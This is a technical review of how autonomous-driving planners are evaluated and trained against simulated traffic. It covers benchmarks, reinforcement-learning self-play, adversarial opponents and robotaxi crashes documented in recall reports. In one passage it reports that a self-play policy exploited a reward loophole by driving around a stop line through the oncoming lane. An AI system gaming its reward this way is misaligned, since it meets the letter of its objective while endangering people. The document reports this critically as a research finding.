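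Hagedorn and colleagues ran these 30 scenes with IDM and SMART traffic. The table also includes PlanCNN, which is a network trained by imitation, and DTPP, which searches a tree of paths using learned forecasts and learned scores.

| Planner | Low density, SMART | Medium density, SMART | High density, SMART | High density, IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 59 | 58 | 53 | 63 |
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 54 | 46 | 62 |
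| DTPP | 58 | 56 | 24 | 73 |
| PlanCNN | 56 | 12 | 0 | 61 |
| PlanTF | 34 | 37 | 42 | 74 |
| Diffusion Planner | 21 | 40 | 27 | 16 |
| CaRL | 69 | 49 | 29 | 66 |

They report that rule-based planners decline gradually as traffic becomes denser, while most planners with learned parts fail abruptly once a scene differs too much from their training. PlanCNN and DTPP failed this way. CaRL's score fell steeply but steadily, by 20 points at each increase in density, and PlanTF's score rose with density. Diffusion Planner did better among SMART cars than among IDM cars at both medium and high density.

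Each density has only ten scenes, so a single crash can lower the score by up to 10 points. CaRL's fall from 66 to 29 at high density could come from four or five scenes. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds 80 rare and dangerous scenes in interPlan's format, also with only ten of each type.

Missed lane changes explain the gradual decline. In the tests by Hallgarten and colleagues, PDM-Closed never reached the target lane in the 30 scenes, never collided, and scored 62 at every density. A score of about 62 therefore means driving well in the wrong lane. That is sensible in dense SMART traffic, where there is often no gap, but PDM-Closed also stays in its lane when the road is nearly empty. CaRL's score of 69 on the nearly empty road suggests that it completed some of the lane changes.

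As in the BARK experiment, a wrong forecast about the merge cannot harm a car that doesn't attempt it. The rule-based planners' steady performance in these scenes is evidence that having a safe default maneuver helps. It is weak evidence on whether searching with a traffic model handles unfamiliar drivers better than a trained policy does, because the search never included the maneuver that caused the problems.

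### An RL policy trained in both kinds of traffic

CaRL's developers, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, wanted a reward simple enough to train on very large amounts of simulated driving. In each time step, the policy earns

reward = share of the route completed × penalty factors − terminal penalty

The penalty factors reduce the reward for faults such as speeding or uncomfortable braking. A collision ends the episode, so the policy loses any further progress it could have made. On nuPlan, the reward also includes a small bonus for every step without such a failure, because the car often finishes its route before the 15 seconds are over. The overall reward gives the policy a reason to keep moving, unlike the reward in the Waymax cross-test.

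After 500 million training steps, CaRL scored 91.3 on Val14 in replayed traffic and 90.6 among IDM cars. With the same change in traffic, Diffusion Planner fell from 89.6 to 82.7 and PlanTF from 84.6 to 76.1. CaRL's network has only 2 million parameters and takes 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 milliseconds for PDM-Closed and 138 for Diffusion Planner.

CaRL's stability may come from having trained with both kinds of traffic rather than from RL itself. Each of its training scenes used replay or IDM cars with equal probability, so neither kind of test traffic was new to it, whereas the imitation-trained planners had learned from recordings alone. PDM-Closed, which had no training, was just as stable, with scores of 92.8 and 92.1.

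The imitation-trained planners also lost points among IDM cars largely because they were held up. PlanTF's progress score fell from 90.7 to 77.2, while its collision score (higher is safer) rose from 94.2 to 95.2. Diffusion Planner lost 8.3 points on progress and 2.8 on collisions. Jaeger and colleagues note that IDM cars regularly block the road in nuPlan, which makes it harder for any planner to complete its route.

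They also trained a version of CaRL for nuPlan, with twice as many steps and a reward that weights progress, time to collision, speed and comfort 5:5:4:2, the same weights the benchmark uses. It scored 93.9 in replay and 93.1 among IDM cars, slightly ahead of PDM-Closed in both. Hagedorn and colleagues list scores of 94 and 93 for CaRL, which match this version. The top policy in their comparison was therefore probably trained with a reward that imitated the benchmark's formula, an advantage it shares with PDM-Closed.

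CaRL was not trained with SMART cars, so they are the better test of how it handles a mismatch between training and test traffic. CaRL, the trained policy, lost 3 points on both Val14 and the hard set, while PDM-Closed, the small search, lost 4 and 2 points respectively. The two were about equally robust to the change of traffic on these sets.

### The opposite result in nuPlan-R

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which came one month after Hagedorn and colleagues' study, replaced IDM with a diffusion model, the same type of network as Diffusion Planner. In its experiments, the new traffic helped most of the imitation-trained planners and hurt rule-based ones. The table compares the two studies on Test14-hard.

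| Planner | IDM, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART | IDM, Peng and colleagues | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| IDM | 62 | 55 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

With IDM traffic, the two studies agree to within about 1.5 points. The disagreement must therefore come from the traffic that replaced it.

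The recorded human drive is the best clue to how the two kinds of traffic differ. On a second set of randomly chosen scenes, it scored 75.86 among IDM cars and 94.25 in nuPlan-R. Both times, the ego vehicle tried to follow the same path, which a person had driven safely. In Jaeger and colleagues' results for Val14, only two of the human drive's measures changed when IDM traffic replaced replayed traffic. Its collision measure fell from 98.8 to 85.6, and its time-to-collision measure fell from 94.3 to 79.8.

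So IDM cars end up where the real cars were not. For example, an IDM car may stop where the real one drove on, and the ego vehicle, repeating its recorded path, hits it from behind. nuPlan's "expert" score among IDM cars is low because of this fault in the simulation, not because of the human driver, so it does not measure what a good driver could achieve.

The human drive's score measures how closely the traffic follows the recording, so a high score doesn't prove that traffic reacts well. The same drive scores about 94 on Val14 in pure log replay, where the other cars don't react at all. By this measure, SMART traffic (76 on Val14) is further from the recordings than IDM traffic (80), although SMART's average displacement error over 8 seconds is far smaller. SMART cars pull out sooner and change lanes, and the replayed human car can't adjust because its path is fixed.

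nuPlan-R stays close to the recordings by design. Its model drives only the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, chosen by their distance, relative speed and difference in heading. All the others repeat their recorded movements. In the study by Hagedorn and colleagues, SMART controls the simulated vehicles throughout the scene.

Results in nuPlan-R accordingly resemble those in log replay. On what appears to be the same random set, *MDG* (2025) lists replay scores of 90.05 for PDM-Closed and 89.19 for Diffusion Planner. The two planners scored 90.62 and 88.46 in nuPlan-R. On the hard set, Vasudevan and colleagues reported a replay score of 65.1 for PDM-Closed, close to its 67.33 in nuPlan-R.

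The two papers' results are therefore largely compatible. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned from recordings, so they do well in traffic that closely follows recordings. They lose points when IDM cars block the road, regain them when nuPlan-R removes the obstruction, and lose more when SMART cars create new situations. Peng and colleagues interpret the gains under nuPlan-R as evidence that learned planners are better at interaction. The gains are stronger evidence that IDM traffic had been lowering these planners' scores, because the new scores are about what we would expect if most of the traffic did not respond.

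PDM-Closed fell below both imitation-trained planners on the hard set, but this result calls for caution because the set consists of the scenes on which PDM-Closed had done worst. That selection puts it at a disadvantage against any competitor. A set built from PlanTF's worst scenes might well favor PDM-Closed. On the random set, the planners ranked in the same order in nuPlan-R as among IDM cars, with PDM-Closed first.

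Neither replacement establishes how the planners would rank in traffic with real drivers. nuPlan-R reproduces recorded traffic more faithfully, including how often cars come close to one another. SMART traffic lets the ego vehicle affect more of what happens, so it tests more of the dynamics gap that Tran and colleagues described, but this is useful only if the simulated cars respond as people would.

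### Whether learned traffic reacts sensibly

For *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording by turning another way, shifting sideways or changing speed. They generated candidate paths with Diffusion Planner and kept those that would cause trouble if the other cars repeated their recorded movements, but that a reasonable driver could handle. They checked the final selection by hand.

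The ego vehicle then follows its new path regardless of what happens, and the traffic network controls everyone else. The main measure is the average number of cars per scene that hit the ego vehicle and are at fault. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also let each network control the ego vehicle along with the other cars, as in the usual realism tests.

| Traffic | Collisions per scene, ego vehicle on its new path | Collisions per scene, network drives everyone |
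|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 | – |
| CTG (diffusion) | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| MTR (transformer) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.01 |

SMART avoided most of the collisions that occurred under log replay, so it does react. But it produced 11 times as many collisions when the ego vehicle did something unusual as when SMART controlled the whole scene. Its good result in the tests by Schofield and colleagues therefore doesn't extend to an ego vehicle that departs from the recording.

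Some of the elevenfold increase reflects harder scenes, since Zhang and colleagues selected the new paths to create conflicts. They give no figure for how often human drivers would have hit the ego vehicle in the same situations. They also did not test IDM, so it is unknown whether SMART avoids such collisions better than the formula it replaced. The diffusion models they tested do not include the one in nuPlan-R.

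More realistic traffic models did not always react better to the ego vehicle. CATK, a refined version of SMART, matched recordings more closely but collided slightly more often with an ego vehicle on an unusual path. CTG had a smaller displacement error than MTR but four times as many collisions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to training by imitation. Recomputing the cars' movements more than once a second generally helped, because the network then received information about the ego vehicle's movements sooner.

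SMART's errors have a limited effect on planner rankings because nuPlan's collision penalty applies only to crashes that the ego vehicle causes. The risk is greater if CaRL is trained among SMART cars, as Hagedorn and colleagues propose. CaRL's training episodes on nuPlan end after any collision unless the ego vehicle is standing still, so SMART's errors could teach it the excessive caution that Schofield and colleagues expect.

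## Training against varied, self-taught and hostile traffic

In training, IDM cars brake too readily for the ego vehicle, replayed cars never brake for it, and cars driven by networks trained on human driving sometimes run into it. Developers who cannot find one accurate traffic model can train a policy among many different drivers, hoping that real traffic falls within their range.

### Random driver parameters

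In the simplest version, the simulator draws each driver's headway, desired speed and other parameters at random for every training episode, and the policy does not receive these values. Suppose that merging gives a reward of 1 in front of a driver who makes room and −10 in front of one who refuses, that waiting gives 0.2, and that one training driver in ten refuses. Merging then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. If the policy receives only present positions and speeds, and these look the same for both types of driver, its best option is to wait for everyone.

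A policy that also sees the last two seconds can better estimate whether a driver will refuse to let it merge. Suppose drivers who refuse close the gap during that time in 90% of cases, and other drivers in 20%. If the gap has stayed open, the chance of a refusal falls from 10% to about 1.4%, so the expected reward for merging is 0.85 and the policy merges. If the gap has closed, the chance rises to 33% and the policy waits. Its average reward is 0.67, compared with 0.2 for a policy that doesn't see those two seconds. RL in varied traffic therefore favors policies that infer a driver's type where the inputs allow it and are cautious toward all drivers where they do not.

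How cautious a policy becomes depends on the mix of drivers in its training traffic. In this example, the policy without memory starts merging in front of everyone once drivers who refuse to yield make up less than about 7% of that traffic. A planner that assumes too wide a range of drivers loses little, because it narrows the range as it observes each car. A policy that cannot do this remains as cautious on the road as it was trained to be.

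Training in varied traffic does not guarantee a competent policy either. Hart and Knoll trained a merging policy in traffic with a wide range of headways, and it still crashed about half the time.

### One network for every road user

Randomizing the formula's parameters only produces drivers that the formula can describe. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained also drive the other cars, so the traffic improves along with the policy. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum because the interactions get harder without anyone designing them.

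*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) combined self-play with randomization. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. At the start of an episode, it gave every road user a route, a body between 0.8 and 7 meters long, its own limits on speed and acceleration, and its own reward weights. A single network chose each road user's actions from that road user's point of view. Each road user collected its own reward, and the PPO algorithm updated the shared network from all of their experience.

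The reward weights produce the different driving styles. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, for example, and a collision costs

α + 0.1 × speed in m/s

with α drawn between 0 and 3 for each driver. At 5 m/s, a crash costs the most careless driver 0.5 points and the most careful one 3.5. Other weights determine how much a driver minds running a red light, braking hard or driving against the traffic. The network receives the reward weights and goal of the car it is driving. It can see the size, position and speed of nearby cars, but not their weights or goals. It has no memory and cannot see other cars' acceleration, so it has little means of identifying a driver's type and has to cope with whatever the driver does next.

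Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also deliberately made some of the drivers unreliable. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. They wanted to train a defensive driver that could stay safe without the cooperation of others. This addresses the problem in the Waymax cross-test, where policies apparently came to rely on IDM cars to brake.

A full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, it cost under $8,000. It took about a trillion steps, whereas the BARK policy, which trained among one type of driver, took at most 3.6 million. Because most driving is uneventful, the training algorithm discarded about 80% of the steps, keeping those that turned out better or worse than the network had estimated. Some skills still developed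 slowly. For example, where several highway lanes narrowed to one, cars in the leftmost lane merged reliably only after 100 billion steps.

### Results in unfamiliar traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested this one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks whose traffic it had never met.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports a nuPlan score of 93.8 among IDM cars, compared with about 92 for the best earlier planner. CaRL, which was trained on nuPlan, scored 90.6, or 93.1 when its reward used nuPlan's weights. The GIGAFLOW policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to replayed pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other cars that ran red lights.

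In the CARLA simulator, where rule-based cars change lanes and pedestrians dart into the road, the GIGAFLOW policy scored an average of 94.7 over three sets of routes. The best earlier driver, which was built for CARLA, scored 88.3. In Waymax, the GIGAFLOW policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes with IDM cars, a rate of 0.42%, while Fu and colleagues' DQN policies had collided in about 5% to 6.5% of such scenes. By the researchers' count, the GIGAFLOW policy could have avoided only five of its 187 collisions.

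This policy succeeded all three times the other drivers changed. This suggests that the BARK policy became less safe because it was trained with only one type of driver, not because trained policies inherently fail when other drivers change.

An important limitation of the tests is that only the starting positions and some of the paths in nuPlan and Waymax came from people, although the paper describes the tests as taking place among human drivers. IDM controlled the cars' speed. IDM cars brake for the vehicle ahead, while some of the simulated drivers used in training gave little weight to avoiding crashes, so the policy was tested in more accommodating traffic than it was trained in. The Waymax cross-test had already suggested that moving from difficult to accommodating traffic is easier than the reverse.

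In the paper's long simulation, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The policy's figure is hard to interpret because it measures how well copies of the policy drive around one another. Every car in the simulation was a copy, set to drive cautiously, and each perceived the others as 10 centimeters larger on every side.

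*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a less successful attempt to follow GIGAFLOW's recipe, with networks a tenth of the size. The better of its two policies, trained on 57 years of driving, collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenes. On the main set of CARLA routes, it hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW but scored 29 to GIGAFLOW's 93. It lost most of its points by running red lights and stop signs. Some of the red-light violations came from a loophole in the reward. The simulated stop line covered only the car's own lane, so the policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane.

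In the same study, 49% of collisions involved at least one simulated driver with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range. By chance, only 19% of pairs would include such a driver. The weight the other driver gave to avoiding a crash made little difference, so training among reckless drivers had not taught the careful ones to avoid them.

Self-play may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained only among replayed and IDM cars with one trained alongside up to ten copies of itself. Their average scores on six closed-loop tests were similar, although the self-play policy had twice as many training updates.

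### Conventions that people do not share

In chess or Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a strategy that holds up against the strongest opponent also holds up against an unusual one. Drivers mostly share the goal of getting past each other without a crash, and they can often do so in more than one way.

Two cars approach a junction, one on a main road and one on a side road. Either rule, "main road first" or "side road first", prevents collisions if both cars follow it. If copies of one policy learn the second rule by driving with each other, they never crash, so training does not replace it with the first. When the policy then meets a person who follows the first rule, both cars wait if the policy is on the main road, and both go if it is on the side road.

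*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tested this in 63 scenes where two copies of the policy would have collided at constant speed. The copies never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line marking the side road's duty to yield changed who went first in only one scene, so the policy was apparently ignoring the line. The policy's reward did not penalize crossing such lines. The policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk.

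More reward terms can correct some of this, if engineers can write them. The developers of that policy say they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded properly.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Instead of writing out the conventions, researchers can take them from recordings. They first train a network to imitate human drivers, and then penalize the self-play policy for departing from it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

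KL = sum over actions of π(a) × ln(π(a) / h(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and h(a) is the probability that the human model assigns to a. If people on the main road drive on in 95% of cases and brake in 5%, a policy that brakes in 90% of cases has a divergence of 2.4, and one that brakes in 10% has a divergence of 0.02. Both conventions earn the same reward for avoiding collisions, so even a small weight on the penalty makes training favour the one closer to human driving.

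*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) combines this penalty with a reward of ln h(a) for each action taken. Its human model is CATK, the refined version of SMART. The table compares the result with ordinary self-play, HR-PPO (an earlier method anchored to a simpler imitation policy) and two imitation networks on Waymo's realism score, where higher is better.

| Method | Realism | Collisions | Displacement error (minADE) |
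|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.7 m |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 4.4% | 12.3 m |
| SPACER | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 17% | 1.8 m |
| CATK | 0.766 | 6% | 1.5 m |

Anchoring brought the policy much closer to the human paths. It did not clearly make the policy safer, because the difference between 3.8% and 3.6% is well within the variation between training runs.

Adding the KL penalty to the task reward raised realism from 0.70 to 0.73, whereas adding the likelihood reward instead lowered it to 0.69. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, may explain the difference. The KL divergence equals minus the average of ln h(a), minus the entropy, and the likelihood reward covers only the first term. If 60% of people turn left at a fork and 40% turn right, always turning left earns an average likelihood reward of −0.51, while copying the human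 split earns −0.67. The likelihood reward therefore pushes the policy toward the most common action, whereas the KL divergence is lowest, at zero, when the policy matches the human split.

Chang and colleagues used a model trained on a large collection of recordings. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how little human driving data would be enough. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained human models on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving, used each as an anchor for 20 billion steps of self-play, and tested the resulting policies among replayed cars. Their KL penalty swaps the roles of π and h, so it penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to actions people commonly take.

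| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data reduced them little further. An imitation network trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, every anchored policy left the road about twice as often as the unanchored one.

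It is less clear that shared conventions explain the improvement, because the anchored policy also drove more slowly. It took an average of 6.4 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 3.8 for the unanchored policy. Slower driving alone would probably prevent some collisions and make others less severe. The other cars replayed human paths, so the test shows that the policy stays out of their way, but not how well it would negotiate with a person. In the 200 most interactive scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

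Cornelisse and colleagues also ran a cross-test much like the one in Waymax. Policies trained among replayed cars had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, less than half the rate of the anchored self-play policies. When copies of the policy drove the other cars, the replay-trained policies' rate rose to 0.8% to 1.2%, while self-play policies anchored to at least half an hour of driving collided in 0.2% of cases or fewer. As in earlier experiments, each policy did best in the kind of traffic it had trained in, but switching traffic raised collision rates by only about one percentage point or less.

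Anchoring a policy to recorded behavior can keep self-play from exploring beyond it, which is *TerraZero*'s criticism of HR-PPO. Recordings also come from particular places. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to another city through self-play on that city's map, but the map presumably contains little about how local drivers treat a merging car.

### Opponents trained to cause crashes

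Random drivers and copies of the policy create dangerous situations by accident. An adversarial driver has a reward for creating them. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used three steps on a simulated highway:

1. They trained an ego policy among rule-based IDM cars.
2. They froze that policy and trained an adversary against it.
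3. They trained a new ego policy among the adversaries.

The adversary received a reward of 1 if only the ego vehicle crashed, 0.5 if both crashed, and −1 if only the adversary crashed. The first policy earned less reward among the adversaries than among IDM cars. The new policy earned more reward among the adversaries than the first and drove longer before crashing. Srinivasan and colleagues report rewards and driving times but no collision rates, and they tested the new policy against the same kind of adversary it had trained with.

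This reward also illustrates the main danger of the method. An adversary earns 0.5 for ramming the ego vehicle, and some of these collisions are unavoidable. Suppose that overtaking earns 1, but one driver in five swerves into any car alongside, causing a crash with a reward of −5. Overtaking then averages −0.2, and the policy learns never to do it. On a road where only one driver in 10,000 behaves that way, overtaking would average 0.999, so the policy would be avoiding a useful maneuver because of a very rare danger. Training needs opponents that are difficult but beatable, and the right difficulty changes as the policy improves.

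### Using the policy's own uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (October 2026), Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues proposed UncArms, a method that rewards opponents for confusing the policy instead of for making it crash. One network drives all 32 road users in a scene. Half of them are neutral and earn only the ordinary reward for driving well. The other half, the probing drivers, also earn a bonus for making their neighbors more uncertain. Each probing driver still has its own trip to complete, which discourages ramming.

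To measure uncertainty, the computer runs the network five times on the same situation, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and checks how far the five answers disagree. For actions, the measure is

entropy of the averaged answer − average entropy of the individual answers

If half the runs give braking a 100% chance and the other half give accelerating a 100% chance, the measure is 0.69. If every run gives each action a 50% chance, it is zero, because the runs do not differ. The measure therefore identifies situations that the network has not learned, rather than those where either action is fine. Marvi and colleagues add the spread of the five value estimates.

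The bonus is the average step-to-step change in this uncertainty among the three nearest road users. If it depended on the level of uncertainty instead, a probing driver could earn it by staying near a car whose uncertainty was already high. As the neutral drivers learn to handle one kind of trouble, the bonus for causing it shrinks and the probing drivers have to find another. The first half of training has no bonus, so that all the drivers learn to drive before the probing starts. In tests, every copy takes the neutral role.

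The comparison methods were ordinary self-play and three other ways of making drivers more varied. The first, DIAYN, rewards the network for developing several recognizably different habits. The second varies how random each driver's choices are, and the third varies three reward weights, as GIGAFLOW does. All were trained on Waymo's scenes for 1.5 billion steps. In the Waymo test, copies of the policy drove all the cars, while in the nuPlan test the other cars followed their recorded paths.

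| Method | Success, Waymo | Collisions, Waymo | Success, nuPlan | Collisions, nuPlan | Unfinished trips, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UncArms | 99.41% | 2.25% | 99.12% | 9.53% | 0.44% |
| Ordinary self-play | 99.29% | 1.92% | 97.97% | 9.61% | 1.27% |
| DIAYN | 98.36% | 4.65% | 97.16% | 13.12% | 1.08% |
| Varied randomness | 98.33% | 5.12% | 95.67% | 12.40% | 2.47% |
| Varied reward weights | 94.70% | 4.60% | 91.82% | 10.95% | 3.97% |

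UncArms had the highest success rate in both tests. It also led on Argoverse 2, a third collection of recorded scenes, with 82.39% against 78.03% for ordinary self-play. But the success and collision rates are hard to reconcile. Marvi and colleagues define success as reaching the goal without a collision, yet they report 99.12% success and 9.53% collisions on nuPlan. These total more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of the same trips.

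Measured by collision rate, UncArms was no safer than ordinary self-play. It collided more often on Waymo's scenes and about equally often on nuPlan and on Argoverse 2 (9.84% against 9.66%). It did complete a larger share of trips, so the probing drivers evidently did not make the policy overcautious, which is the usual worry with hostile traffic. But these results do not show that it copes better with dangerous drivers.

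Varying the reward weights did worst, which seems to contradict GIGAFLOW's results. The likely reason is that one network had to learn to drive both carefully and carelessly with less than a six-hundredth of GIGAFLOW's training steps, so the variety reduced its competence more than it improved its robustness.

Marvi and colleagues also found that uncertainty predicts failure. They sorted drives on Waymo's scenes by how uncertain the policy was. In the most uncertain tenth, 14.96% ended in a collision, off the road or unfinished, compared with 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth. This 14.8-fold difference is between hard and easy situations for the same policy, so it doesn't show how UncArms compares with other methods. A car could still use rising uncertainty as a warning to hand control to a more cautious system. However, the surrounding drivers in the test were all copies of the policy,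 and a car would need the warning most among drivers unlike any it had trained with.

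## Prediction failures and search-based planning on public roads

Operators of automated cars have attributed several crashes on public roads to a wrong prediction of what another road user would do. Most of these explanations are in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. A recall of a robotaxi fleet usually means a software update, and Cruise, Waymo and Zoox had already installed their updates before they filed the reports on the crashes below.

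### Wrong about what a driver would do

On February 14, 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, stopped near the right edge of a wide lane because sandbags blocked its way. As it moved back toward the center of the lane, a city bus approached from behind. By Google's account, the software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror and also assumed it would yield. The car, moving at less than 2 mph, hit the side of the bus, which was traveling at about 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. Google issued no recall but changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

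This resembles the lane-change example from earlier sections, in which the planner expects the rear driver to make room. The person in the car made the same mistake, so it can happen without an unusual flaw in the software.

A driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a more serious crash in San Francisco on June 3, 2022, while making an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). An oncoming driver was doing about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this driver would turn right, into the path of Cruise's car. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other driver then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the right rear of Cruise's car. *GM's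 Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reported two injuries.

Braking made sense if the other driver was going to turn right, but it left Cruise's car in the path of a driver going straight. The emergency feature could not detect the error because it relied on the wrong forecast, as did the planner's safety check in the lane-change example.

Cruise stopped making unprotected left turns and reduced its service area until July 6, when it installed software with better forecasts for such conditions. Cruise concluded that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. The police found the other driver most at fault. A fuller draft of Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) shows that the company filed the report at NHTSA's suggestion.

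Cruise also reported that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. The crash was therefore rare, but the figure doesn't show how good the forecast was, because most of those turns presumably involved nobody speeding in a turn lane. If ten turns did involve such a driver, and the driver went straight each time, one crash would mean a 10% failure rate in that situation.

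In Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, the software in a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, made the opposite mistake and did not predict that a driver would yield. The empty robotaxi was approaching a car creeping out of a driveway. Its software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered right. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the other driver had stopped to let the robotaxi pass. The two vehicles collided, but no one was injured.

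Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) called the forecast "inaccurately confident". Confidence can change the maneuver even if the most likely forecast stays the same. Suppose that steering right avoids a crash if the other car pulls out and causes one if it stops. The planner assigns a penalty of 100 points to a crash and 10 to braking hard in the lane, whatever the other driver does. If it gives pulling out a probability of 95%, steering has an average penalty of 5 points, so it steers. At 70%, the average penalty for steering is 30 points, so it brakes.

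Zoox suspended its driverless service and within two days found through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph. Zoox did not explain the threshold, but stopping distance may be part of the reason. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car needs about 27 meters to stop from 40 mph and 10 meters from 25 mph, so a slower car can wait longer to see what the other driver will do.

### Wrong about how a vehicle moves

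Other crashes came from wrong assumptions about the vehicle itself. On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car's software had identified both sections, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus entered the lane. The bus then slowed.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software treated the hidden front section of the bus as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (The Robot Report, *A Cruise robotaxi seemingly rear-ended a bus in San Francisco*).

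This was only partly a sensing problem, because the car had a clear view of the rear section, which it was about to hit. The forecast relied more on an assumption about the hidden section than on the visible slowing of the rear one. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and knew of no other collision that the fault had caused.

In Phoenix on December 11, 2023, a tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, with part of the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

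Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crashes to a wrong forecast of the towed pickup's motion but does not describe what the software predicted. Normally, a car travels roughly in the direction it points, and a trailer follows the vehicle that pulls it. The pickup did neither because its rearmost wheels were turned and held it at a constant angle.

Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, but every car running the same software is likely to make the same mistake when it meets such an object. One tow truck therefore led to two crashes. Some human drivers would probably have misjudged it too, but not all in the same way.

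These errors also show a limit of methods that estimate a driver's traits on the road. No value for headway, desired speed or politeness describes a pickup traveling sideways, so engineers have to change the model itself.

| Crash | Kind of error | Vehicles recalled | Days from crash to completed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, bus | Intent | None | – |
| Cruise, left turn | Intent | 80 | 33 |
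| Cruise, articulated bus | Motion | 300 | 2 |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Motion | 444 | 32 |
| Zoox, car in driveway | Intent | 270 | 9 |

The recall numbers include every vehicle that had the software, not just those that made the mistake. The short repair times show that companies can correct a specific forecast quickly, but the filings don't describe the changes in enough detail to tell whether engineers changed a rule, retrained a network or did something else.

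### Braking for a collision that was not coming

A forecast can also be too pessimistic. In April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle, crossing from its left to its right. According to the chronology Zoox gave NHTSA, the software incorrectly predicted a collision and braked too hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle. Four days earlier, in Las Vegas, another Zoox test vehicle had braked too hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating behind the vehicle hit it.

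In San Francisco, the response to the forecast probably helped cause the kind of event it was meant to prevent. This is a real-road example of the dynamics gap that Tran and colleagues described. A recording of the motorcycle passing a vehicle that kept its speed would have contained no crash to forecast.

NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Its investigation covered 258 vehicles and ended after Zoox filed a recall in March 2025. Zoox had argued that the two braking problems were not defects because both were unlikely and of low severity. It reported no further cases after April 28, 2024.

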